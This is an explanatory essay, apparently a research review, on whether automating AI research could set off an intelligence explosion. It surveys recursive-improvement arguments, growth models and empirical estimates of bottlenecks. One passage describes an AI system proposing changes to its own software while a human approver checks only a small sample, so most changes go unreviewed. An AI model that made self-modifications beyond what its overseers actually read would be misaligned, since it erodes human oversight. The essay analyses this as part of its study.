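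The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a plan for using technology to help people understand complex situations and solve problems. The Stanford Research Institute and the US Air Force's research office paid for the study, according to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, and more funding and a research centre followed. Engelbart's team planned to build tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email.

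Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, and it did not come close. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson points out that the team's tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

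### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive" because the tools sped up only a small part of the work of inventing better tools. Engelbart rightly praised how easy it is to cut and paste text on a computer. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent becomes 2 percent. The gain is limited because software cannot rewrite the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments.

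Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that translates programs into efficient machine instructions. A programmer who runs the compiler on its own code might make it 50 percent faster. But the faster compiler still produces the same instructions, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

He also argued that a small team gets most of its progress from other people. If a team creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. Engelbart bought chips and electricity from other companies and could not improve them. But Yudkowsky didn't think owning a chip factory and a power station would have been enough, because he judged the gains from using computers to make computers too weak to sustain themselves.

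Engelbart's failure therefore has several possible causes: lost funding, a small team, dependence on outsiders, and minds that the tools could not improve. Only the last distinguishes people from AI, since a small AI project could also run out of money or depend on other people's chips and discoveries. One failed project is not enough evidence to tell which cause mattered most.

The computer industry as a whole is a better test, because it was large, well funded and made most of its own progress. For decades its engineers used existing chips to design new ones, yet doubling chip density took more and more researchers despite the better tools. Human minds may have been the constraint, or chips may have become harder for any kind of mind to improve.

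### The argument from a fixed mind

Yudkowsky's point about minds amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Better tools speed up the making of tools.
2. Making tools requires human minds, which stay the same.
3. A necessary input that stays the same limits how much better tools can speed up the work.
4. When AI does the research, the research also improves the mind that does it.

If all four are true, a human tool-using team should slow down in circumstances where a team of AI systems would not.

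A small example makes the argument precise. Suppose a worker and a tool each do half of every job, one after the other, and a job takes one day. If the tool becomes T times as fast, the worker's half still takes half a day and the tool's half takes 1/(2T) days. The team's output is therefore

2T/(1 + T) jobs a day,

which never exceeds two. In each round, the team uses its output to improve the tool, and T rises by half of that output. Starting from T = 1, output is 1 and T rises to 1.5. Output is then 1.2, so T rises to 2.1. After four rounds T is 3.5, and its growth has fallen from 50 percent in the first round to 26 percent in the fourth.

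If the worker speeds up along with the tool, each half of the job takes 1/(2T) days and output is T. T keeps growing by 50 percent a round and reaches 5.1 after four rounds. After ten rounds, T is 58 for the team whose worker improves and 8.6 for the team whose worker does not.

Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

| Assumptions | Tool speed after four rounds | Growth in the fourth round |
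|---|---|---|
| Worker unchanged, does half the job | 3.5 | 26% |
| Worker unchanged, does a tenth of the job | 4.5 | 41% |
| Worker improves with the tool | 5.1 | 50% |
| Worker unchanged, does half the job; tools get harder to improve | 2.6 | 14% |
| Worker improves; tools get harder to improve | 3.0 | 20% |

In the last two rows, each round's gain is half of output divided by T, so a tool that is twice as good takes twice as much work to improve by the same amount. The team whose worker improves now adds 0.5 to T every round, so its growth rate falls towards zero. Having an improving worker still helps, since T reaches 3.0 after four rounds instead of 2.6, but it does not prevent the slowdown. The team with the unchanging worker would reach a higher T than 3.0 in four rounds if tools did not get harder to improve.

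None of the teams in the table accelerates. Even with an improving worker and no added difficulty, the growth exponent p is only 1, so any increase in difficulty lowers it below 1. Growth accelerates only if output rises faster than the quality of the tool, for example because better software also lets more AI workers run on the same chips. An improving worker removes one cause of slowing but is not enough for an explosion. AI research may also need inputs that stay fixed, such as the time an experiment takes.

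The example also shows a flaw in the claim that a fixed necessary input limits the gain. Output per round has a ceiling only if sigma is below one, as it is here, and even then the tool itself has no ceiling. T keeps rising forever, eventually by almost one unit a round. If people do only a tenth of the job, four rounds of data would hardly distinguish a team heading for a ceiling from one that isn't.

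### Can people improve the human input?

People with tools have accumulated advantages in the past without any change in the human brain. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models how this could have happened through feedback between population and ideas, which Erdil and Besiroglu think AI workers would restore. The model predicts that the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which corresponds to a p of 2. Kremer found that this roughly fits most of human history.

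Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Technology and population grew faster over the following millennia in the regions that started with more people. There are few such regions, they differed in much besides population, and estimates of prehistoric populations are rough. But if Kremer is even approximately right, people with tools once had the kind of self-sustaining acceleration that writers on AI expect from machines.

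This is the strongest argument for Hanson's side, and it fits the worked example. If the team hires workers in proportion to the speed of its tools, instead of improving its one worker, the human half of the work speeds up just as much and output is again T. A fixed amount of human labor limits a team, whether or not its workers' minds improve.

Societies can also improve how those minds work. Schools teach in a few years what took centuries to discover, and writing lets people use the ideas of those who died long ago. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that computers had not yet improved human thinking as much as the Scientific Revolution had. If so, ideas can improve thought without any change in the brain.

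However, population growth no longer follows technology in rich countries, and even when it did, new researchers took decades to grow up. Education adds another limit. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (Jones, 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, but this leaves fewer years for research. If a career runs from 25 to 65 and training comes to last until 33, inventors lose a fifth of their working years. They can also specialise more narrowly, but then they need larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones found both responses among American inventors, who were older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams than their predecessors.

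The burden of knowledge slows human teams, but AI teams might avoid this slowdown because developers can copy a trained system instead of training each new one from scratch. However, a tool that supplied the missing expertise would let people start contributing sooner and work in smaller teams, without changing their brains.

### A colleague made of software

Researchers tested something close to this at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports results for 791 of the company's professionals, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had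 written them or how.

| Condition | Gain in quality over people working alone without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 standard deviations |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 means that the average proposal from one person with AI was better than about 64 percent of those from people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and adding a colleague to a person who already had AI barely improved the proposals. The AI also seems to have supplied some of the colleague's expertise. Research staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it.

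So AI could replace the second person, at least for a day's work on early ideas. The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining person was necessary. It also measured a gain in level rather than growth, because nobody used the better proposals to improve the AI. Most of the benefit came from better initial ideas, and the AI did not make people better at choosing among them.

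### Which human skills limit a better tool?

The working paper *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes three human abilities that bear on how much people's choices are worth as tools improve. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement, such as doing the calculations for a design. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgement is the ability to tell which action is worth taking, such as which treatment to choose after a diagnosis.

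In their basic model, a worker spots an opportunity, acts on it and looks for the next, until one day there is none to be found. If γ (gamma) is the chance of spotting the next opportunity, then

total value = γ/(1 − γ) × net gain per opportunity.

A worker with a γ of 0.5 completes one improvement on average before running out of opportunities, and a worker with a γ of 0.9 completes nine. If a tool raises the net gain per opportunity from 1 to 2, it is worth 1 to the first worker and 9 to the second. Opportunity judgement therefore always complements the tool, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. The tool replaces implementation skill, because a worker who is bad at calculations gains most from a machine that does them.

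Payoff judgement, such as knowing the right treatment for a diagnosis, is a less certain complement to AI tools. A tool that helps with diagnosis also gives the doctor a reason to put in less effort. If the doctor's effort falls so far that diagnoses become less accurate, knowing the right treatment becomes less valuable. Payoff judgement therefore complements the tool only if the tool's help outweighs the lost effort.

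The model also gives a more specific version of the fixed-mind argument. With a perfect tool, every attempt succeeds at no cost. A worker with a γ of 0.9 who judges payoffs correctly 80 percent of the time then gets 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 times the value of one improvement, and a better tool cannot raise this figure. But raising γ to 0.95 more than doubles it, because the worker then completes 19 improvements instead of nine. Once tools are good at carrying out ideas, an AI that is better at noticing what to try next could have a large advantage over people with tools.

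Agrawal and colleagues expect automation to have a disadvantage, because they assume that an automated system works with judgement that its designers fixed in advance, and that this judgement is at best as good as a person's would be on the day. If the system notices only 90 percent of the opportunities that a worker with a γ of 0.9 would notice, its γ is 0.81 and it completes 4.3 improvements instead of nine. Better tools can also make full automation less attractive, since they make the worker's judgement more valuable. Full automation has been slow in some cases, such as telephone switching, which took AT&T nearly a century to automate.

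This comparison favours people because it lets the tools improve while the automated system stays the same. It fits software that follows prewritten rules much better than an AI system that changes its plan during a task. If AI judgement matched or surpassed human judgement, the model's result would reverse. The paper shows what AI would have to improve to escape the limits of tool-using teams, but it provides no evidence that AI will do so.

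### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) of the research organisation RAND estimated the difference between AI that helps people and AI that replaces them. In his Tool World, AI raises the productivity of human researchers but can't work independently. In his Agent World, AI systems can take any job in production or research, and their number grows as society invests in chips. Research in both worlds follows an equation like the one Charles Jones published in 1995.

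Many of the inputs are unknown, so Sytsma chose ranges for them. For example, an agent in production does the work of between one and ten people, while a tool makes a researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. He then drew values at random from these ranges 1,000 times and simulated an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 with each set:

| Scenario | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
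|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. Much of this gap comes from a minority of simulations with explosive growth. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65 percent larger after 20 years. In about 2 percent of simulations, it grows slightly more slowly than Tool World's because agents are inefficient and chips are scarce.

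The result is weak evidence about whether human minds are a bottleneck. Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as an economy that population growth holds back. Tool World also leaves out improvement in the tools, which is the feature that interested Hanson. In each simulation, the boost that tools give to researchers stays the same for all 20 years. A fairer comparison would give people improving tools and test whether growth still fell behind Agent World's.

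Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold. Agent World economies grow only a little faster than Tool World when AI makes up 10 to 50 percent of the research workforce, but over 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045 when it makes up more than 90 percent. He suggests that partial adoption might therefore bring only a fraction of the benefits.

Some of this jump comes from measuring AI by its share of the workforce. A 10 percent share means one AI researcher for every nine people, a 50 percent share means one for every person, and a 90 percent share means nine for every person. If the number of human researchers stays the same, the step from 50 to 90 percent adds nine times as many AI researchers as the step from 10 to 50 percent. The share also results from the random draws, and the draws that produce a high share include cheap and capable agents. The simulations therefore do not show that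 an economy with poor agents would take off if it used more of them.

### When a tool stops being a tool

By the definition of a human tool-using team, AI stops being a tool when no human mind is necessary. Its effect on growth can stop resembling a tool's much earlier. In the worked example, suppose the part of the job that only the worker can do halves every round, from a half to a quarter to an eighth, while the tool takes over the rest. Growth falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent, stays there for several rounds, then slowly climbs back towards 50. By the tenth round, the worker still has to do a thousandth of every job, but the team grows almost as fast as if the worker had improved as much as the tool.

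If the human part shrinks more slowly, it becomes the bottleneck. When it falls by a fifth each round, growth settles at about 25 percent a round, because the same worker can finish 25 percent more jobs each time. If it stops shrinking, growth falls towards zero. Whether growth lasts depends on how the human part of the work changes relative to the speed of the tools, so we cannot judge it from the share of work AI does at one moment, even if that share is 90 or 99 percent.

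Hanson's tool-using teams and Yudkowsky's self-improving AI are therefore two ends of a range. A team can move from the first toward the second by giving machines more of the work that people once had to do, without ever removing the last person. The economic reasons to keep automating would be strong. Sytsma estimates that, if the agents were safe, staying in Tool World until 2045 would cost an economy the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of its 2025 output.

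We also can't infer much from a person's presence about how much the work depends on them. Suppose an AI system proposes changes to its own software, and an engineer must approve each one, which takes an hour. The engineer gets through eight a day, whether the system proposes ten or ten thousand. If the engineer instead checks one proposal in a hundred and lets the rest through, the team can make 800 changes a day with the same engineer and AI, but no human will have read 792 of them.

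## The components of an AI advantage

An AI research workforce could be larger than a human one, think faster, cost less for the same work, do better work and more kinds of it, and pass on what one member learns to all the others. Some of these advantages might speed up research only once, when AI takes over the work, while others might keep growing because the research they speed up makes them larger.

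### Early lists

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the possible advantages of minds that run on computers into four groups. Better hardware could let them think faster or consider more things at once. Self-improvement could give them better algorithms and new mental modules for particular kinds of problems. They could cooperate by copying themselves, sharing goals and exchanging skills. They might also lack some human handicaps, such as overconfidence.

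In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave a similar list of ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about two billion cycles. That ratio of ten million does not measure how much faster a computer would think, since the computer may need many cycles to do what a brain does in one step.

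Human organisations already have some of these advantages. Sotala observes that they can add people to do more work in parallel, but cannot make anyone think faster. This matters when some steps have to wait for others. If workers can split up only nine tenths of a project, 1,000 of them finish it about ten times as fast as one. A single worker who thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes it 1,000 times as fast, unless they have to wait for something else, such as an experiment.

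With a fixed set of chips, though, developers have to trade the number of AI copies against the speed of each. Chips that can run 1,000 copies at human speed might run 100 copies at ten times that speed.

### Which gains feed further gains?

Sotala points out that a mind running 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year, so even a small advantage would accumulate. This lead would grow only at a steady rate of about a year per decade. The advantage compounds if the faster mind uses its extra time to make itself faster still, for example by designing better processors.

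All six components can work in either way:

| Component | Gain when AI takes over | How the gain could feed further gains |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | As many researchers as the chips can run | Research makes AI cheaper to run or pays for more chips |
| Speed | Quicker results on work that people cannot divide | Research produces faster chips and software |
| Cost per unit of work | More research for the same money | Research cuts the cost again |
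| Quality of work | Fewer mistakes and better choices | Better researchers build even better ones |
| Range of tasks | Less waiting for people | Research enables AI to do further tasks |
| Shared learning | Each copy starts with what the others know | Shared skills help the copies learn faster |

Some gains also have an obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI could not repeat such an increase without buying far more chips.

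AI might also have disadvantages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches people at research, it will have more copies and think faster, but will generalise less well and need more data to learn. A disadvantage that lengthens every step by the same percentage slows progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating. Suppose three steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and a shortage of data makes each 50 percent longer. They now take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, and each step is still a quarter shorter than the last. But if the delay grew to 100 percent by the second step, that step would also take 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

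### Learning from every copy

Shared learning is perhaps the hardest advantage for people to match. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that regularly synchronise their memories, so that each knows what all the others learned in the past hour. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, discusses Patel's view that once AI can learn on the job as people do, shared learning could produce an "intelligence explosion" even without better algorithms.

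The gain could be large. With 250 working days in a year, a million copies would collect 4,000 years of work experience in a day. But if the number of copies stays the same, they add the same amount of experience each year, so their total doubles in the second year, grows by half in the third and by a third in the fourth. For growth to accelerate, experience would have to lead to more experience, for example by making the AI so useful that companies run more copies. Many copies would also learn the same lessons, which would reduce the amount of useful experience.

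Researchers have tested sharing on a small scale. In *Synergy* (2026), a new AI agent received experience from earlier runs it had not taken part in. In about one task in five, the agent without this experience left things worse than if it had done nothing, and sharing the experience almost eliminated these failures. *EpiCon* (2026) reports smaller gains from a shared memory. Averaged over eleven benchmarks, the gain was 3.2 percentage points when the memory passed between different underlying models and 4.2 when it passed between different harnesses, the software that organises a model's work.

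*EpiCon* also tested whether the benefits can return to the original contributor. One system built a memory from 1,000 questions, and another used that memory and added to it while working on 1,000 different questions. The first system then did better on 4,388 new questions with the enlarged memory than with its original memory. The test covered one full cycle of a feedback loop, so it cannot show whether the gains would grow or shrink over repeated cycles.

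Bostrom warned that minds could exchange memories easily only if they stored them in a common format. The agents in *XferAgent* (2026) avoid this problem by sharing their experience as text. People do the same when they write manuals, so AI's advantage here is mainly that it can read more quickly and completely. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots all contribute to one policy, the program that chooses their actions, and every robot receives the improved version. Humans have no close equivalent to this. Human experts provide the initial training, and the robots then learn from one another's successes.

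These results mostly concern closely related tasks. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) notes that methods for sharing memory generally assume the agents do the same, similar or cooperative tasks. For Patel's prediction to hold, lessons from one job would have to help with very different jobs.

### Adding up effective labour

Cunningham and colleagues combine the number and quality of AI researchers in a single formula for effective research labour:

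N = K × C^γ.

K is inference compute, the computing power used to run trained AI systems, and C is their capability. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much better AI adds to research compared with more AI. In growth rates, the formula becomes a sum:

growth of N = growth of K + γ × growth of C.

Cunningham and colleagues measure C using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They define C so that each extra point on the index multiplies it by e, or about 2.72. Existing estimates then put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, which means one extra point is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more copies. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of AI.

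If K counts only chips, the formula misses software that lets each chip do more work at the same capability. Writing K as the number of chips times the work per chip solves this:

growth of N = growth of chips + growth of work per chip + γ × growth of C.

Suppose a laboratory's AI systems do the work of 100 researchers. Over a year, the laboratory doubles its chips, better software triples the work per chip, and the capability index rises by 3.5 points. With γ at 0.2, the rise in capability doubles the value of each copy. The AI systems now do the work of 100 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 researchers, an increase of 1 + 1.58 + 1 = 3.58 doublings.

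Research also needs people and experiments, so 12 times as much AI labour may make it less than 12 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the research budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If running AI takes a tenth of the budget, one percent more AI labour adds 0.1 percent to research effort. If the elasticity stayed constant, 12 times as much AI labour would multiply research effort by 12^0.1, an increase of 28 percent. The elasticity would probably change during such a large increase in AI labour, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

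### Dividing the credit

In the example, AI labour rose by the equivalent of 1,100 researchers. How much of this increase came from the new chips depends on the order in which we count the changes. The chips add 100 researchers if we count them first, because they double the total from 100 to 200, but 600 if we count them last, because they then double it from 600 to 1,200.

One solution is the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, which averages each component's contribution over every possible order. Another is to give each component its share of the doublings:

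| Change | Researchers added if counted first | If counted last | Shapley average | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many chips | 100 | 600 | 317 | 28% |
| Three times the work per chip | 200 | 800 | 467 | 44% |
| Twice the quality | 100 | 600 | 317 | 28% |
| Total | 400 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 100% |

The contributions add up to too few researchers if every change is counted first, and to too many if every change is counted last. The Shapley averages add up to the correct total, and here they give nearly the same percentages as the doublings.

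The two conventions can also give different results. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from algorithms. Hardware gets 0.002 percent of the credit if its gain is counted first and 99.9 percent if it is counted last. The Shapley average gives hardware half the credit, while counting doublings gives it 39 percent.

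More data cannot settle which percentage is right, because the disagreement is about how to define a contribution. A claim that copying accounts for 40 percent of AI's advantage therefore means little unless its author states the convention used. It is clearer to give the multipliers, or to say how much research would be lost without a particular component. In the example, removing the new chips would halve AI labour.

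### Can more researchers replace better ones?

The formula N = K × C^γ assumes that enough copies of a weaker system can always match a stronger one. With γ at 0.2, a system 10 points behind on the capability index needs 7.4 times as many copies, and one 30 points behind needs about 400 times as many. The formula applies the same ratios to every kind of research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the same assumption in the standard model of research. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

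Patel raises a related doubt in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*. Some people expect a million copies of an automated researcher to work out how AI can learn from experience as well as people do. Patel compares this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes up for it in volume. The comparison holds if inventing a better way to learn requires the very ability that the copies lack. But inventors do not always need the abilities they build into machines. Engineers, for example, built calculators that did arithmetic faster than the engineers could.

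History does not settle the question either. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader argued that there may be 1,000 times as many composers today as in the eighteenth century, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. Another replied that in science, earlier researchers had already made the easiest discoveries. Either explanation could account for why great discoveries have not increased as much as the number of researchers.

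### Why both margins have to improve

Tadepalli's model separates two ways for AI to improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, and sigma between tasks is below one.

Of the six components, only the range of tasks belongs to capability. Tadepalli counts better work on a task as a gain in efficiency, treating brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work at a lower cost. Tadepalli acknowledges that the objection about Radford therefore still applies within each task.

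Two ceilings limit the research that people and AI can do together. One is their total labour, L + X, where L is the number of human researchers and X is AI labour in researcher-equivalents. The other comes from tasks that only people can do. If α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With Tadepalli's main value for sigma, 0.61, the model's formula gives the following amounts of research, where human researchers working without AI would produce 1:

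| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human | 100 times human | 1,000 times human | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If people still have to do half the tasks, raising AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times human labour adds almost nothing. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising AI's share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds almost nothing either, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

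Research then improves AI technology according to Jones's equation, in which lambda measures how little research is duplicated and beta measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli assumes that each one percent improvement in technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ (mu) percent. In the long run, research grows only as fast as the lower of the two ceilings allows. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

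- efficiency return: r_E = λη/β > 1
- capability return: r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return is the return to research from the basic model of automated research, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If both returns exceed one, growth in the model is singular.

When Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combined software with chips, they added the returns, so a strong loop could make up for a weak one. Here, whether progress accelerates depends on the lower return. If the capability return is 3 but the efficiency return is 0.8, progress eventually slows down. However, growth can accelerate even though people always keep some of the tasks, if the share they keep shrinks fast enough.

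### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates to get efficiency growth of 0.92 a year in continuous terms, or about 2.5-fold. Staff at leading laboratories grew by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above one.

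Tadepalli gives half the weight in the efficiency figure to a study of how fast the price of running AI fell after adjusting for better hardware. This study alone would give a return of 1.36. The other three estimates, which concern the efficiency of training AI rather than running it, average out to a return of 0.78. The best estimate is above one only because of this weighting.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software. To convert the horizon into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Under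 this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, about 60 percent. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Return | Best estimate | Median simulation | 95 percent interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
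| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the efficiency return is too low in 37 percent, only the capability return in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust, because the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

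Tadepalli also calculates how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if researchers knew one input exactly. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of it. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 percent depends on combinations of efficiency growth with the other inputs, so it can't be attributed to either alone, which is the attribution problem again.

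### Long tasks and missing inputs

The capability estimate relies on very little evidence about long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the Pareto distribution to tasks that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. Of the 96 tasks, only 15 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If the distribution is instead fitted to all tasks over one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30 percent of the remaining human work, and the capability return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. If tasks also could not substitute for one another (a sigma of zero), the return would be about 0.5. If AI could never do some of the research, however long its horizon became, the share of human-only tasks would stop shrinking and the model could not produce an explosion.

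METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. AI could therefore handle a day-long test task well before it could handle a day of ordinary research.

The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power used to train new systems and run experiments. A laboratory could therefore meet both conditions and still slow down because it could not test its ideas. On the other hand, the model would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, although Tadepalli notes that other forecasts give such judgement a major role in an intelligence explosion. The model also does not cover research without people, where the ceiling set by human-only tasks would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

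## What could hold the loop back

Besides thinking, AI research needs chips to test ideas and to train the finished systems, data to train them on, and some way of telling whether a change has helped. If AI makes thinking plentiful while one of these stays scarce, better AI adds less and less to research. In the models, this lowers an elasticity in the feedback loop, which lowers the growth exponent p.

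### Chips for experiments

Suppose 100 researchers have one idea each per month, and their laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. If AI raises the number of researchers to 10,000, there are 10,000 ideas but still only 100 tests. The extra researchers help only if they pick better ideas or design better tests. How far they can make up for the shortage of chips depends on sigma, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips for experiments.

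Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experimental chips to Charles Jones's research equation. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth then depends on sigma:

| Sigma between labour and chips | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
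| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's exponent (above 2 if the exponent is 0.5) |
| Below 1 | Beta below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is demanding because it implies that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But these conditions apply to the long run. If sigma is only slightly below one, the ceiling on research may be hundreds of times its starting level, which leaves room for a long acceleration.

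To estimate sigma, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, so if chips can easily replace people, a company minimizing costs should have bought far more computing power per employee. Across 27 yearly observations, computing power per employee rose 2.58 percent for each one percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, which makes sigma 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

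But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be far too small to reveal much about the systems of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading systems. Those systems grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. This version gave a sigma of −0.10. Sigma can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

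Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two answers. The first uses better data. But if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, and it changed the result completely. They also warn that their data cover only four companies, that the headcounts include staff who do no research, and that some of the wages are estimates.

The weakest number is the computing power used for research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio also keeps the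 number of large experiments constant in the data, so the second version has to estimate the effect of an input that never varies.

The first result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate it differently, sigma falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all such checks, but this change takes sigma below the critical threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

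### Would better researchers need fewer chips?

Better software reduces the compute that each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson argued, but this gain disappears if experiments have to grow as fast as the systems that the same software makes possible. Researchers could still learn more from each experiment, which Whitfill and Wu represent with a factor x. If researchers can predict how a full-sized system will behave from a trial a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the same chips support 1,000 times as many useful experiments. However, a fixed x, no matter how large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so x has to keep growing as AI improves. If each doubling of software efficiency doubled x, experiments would multiply as fast as AI researchers and r would only have to exceed one. If each doubling raised x by 41 percent, an explosion would still be possible with sigma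 below one, but r would have to exceed two.

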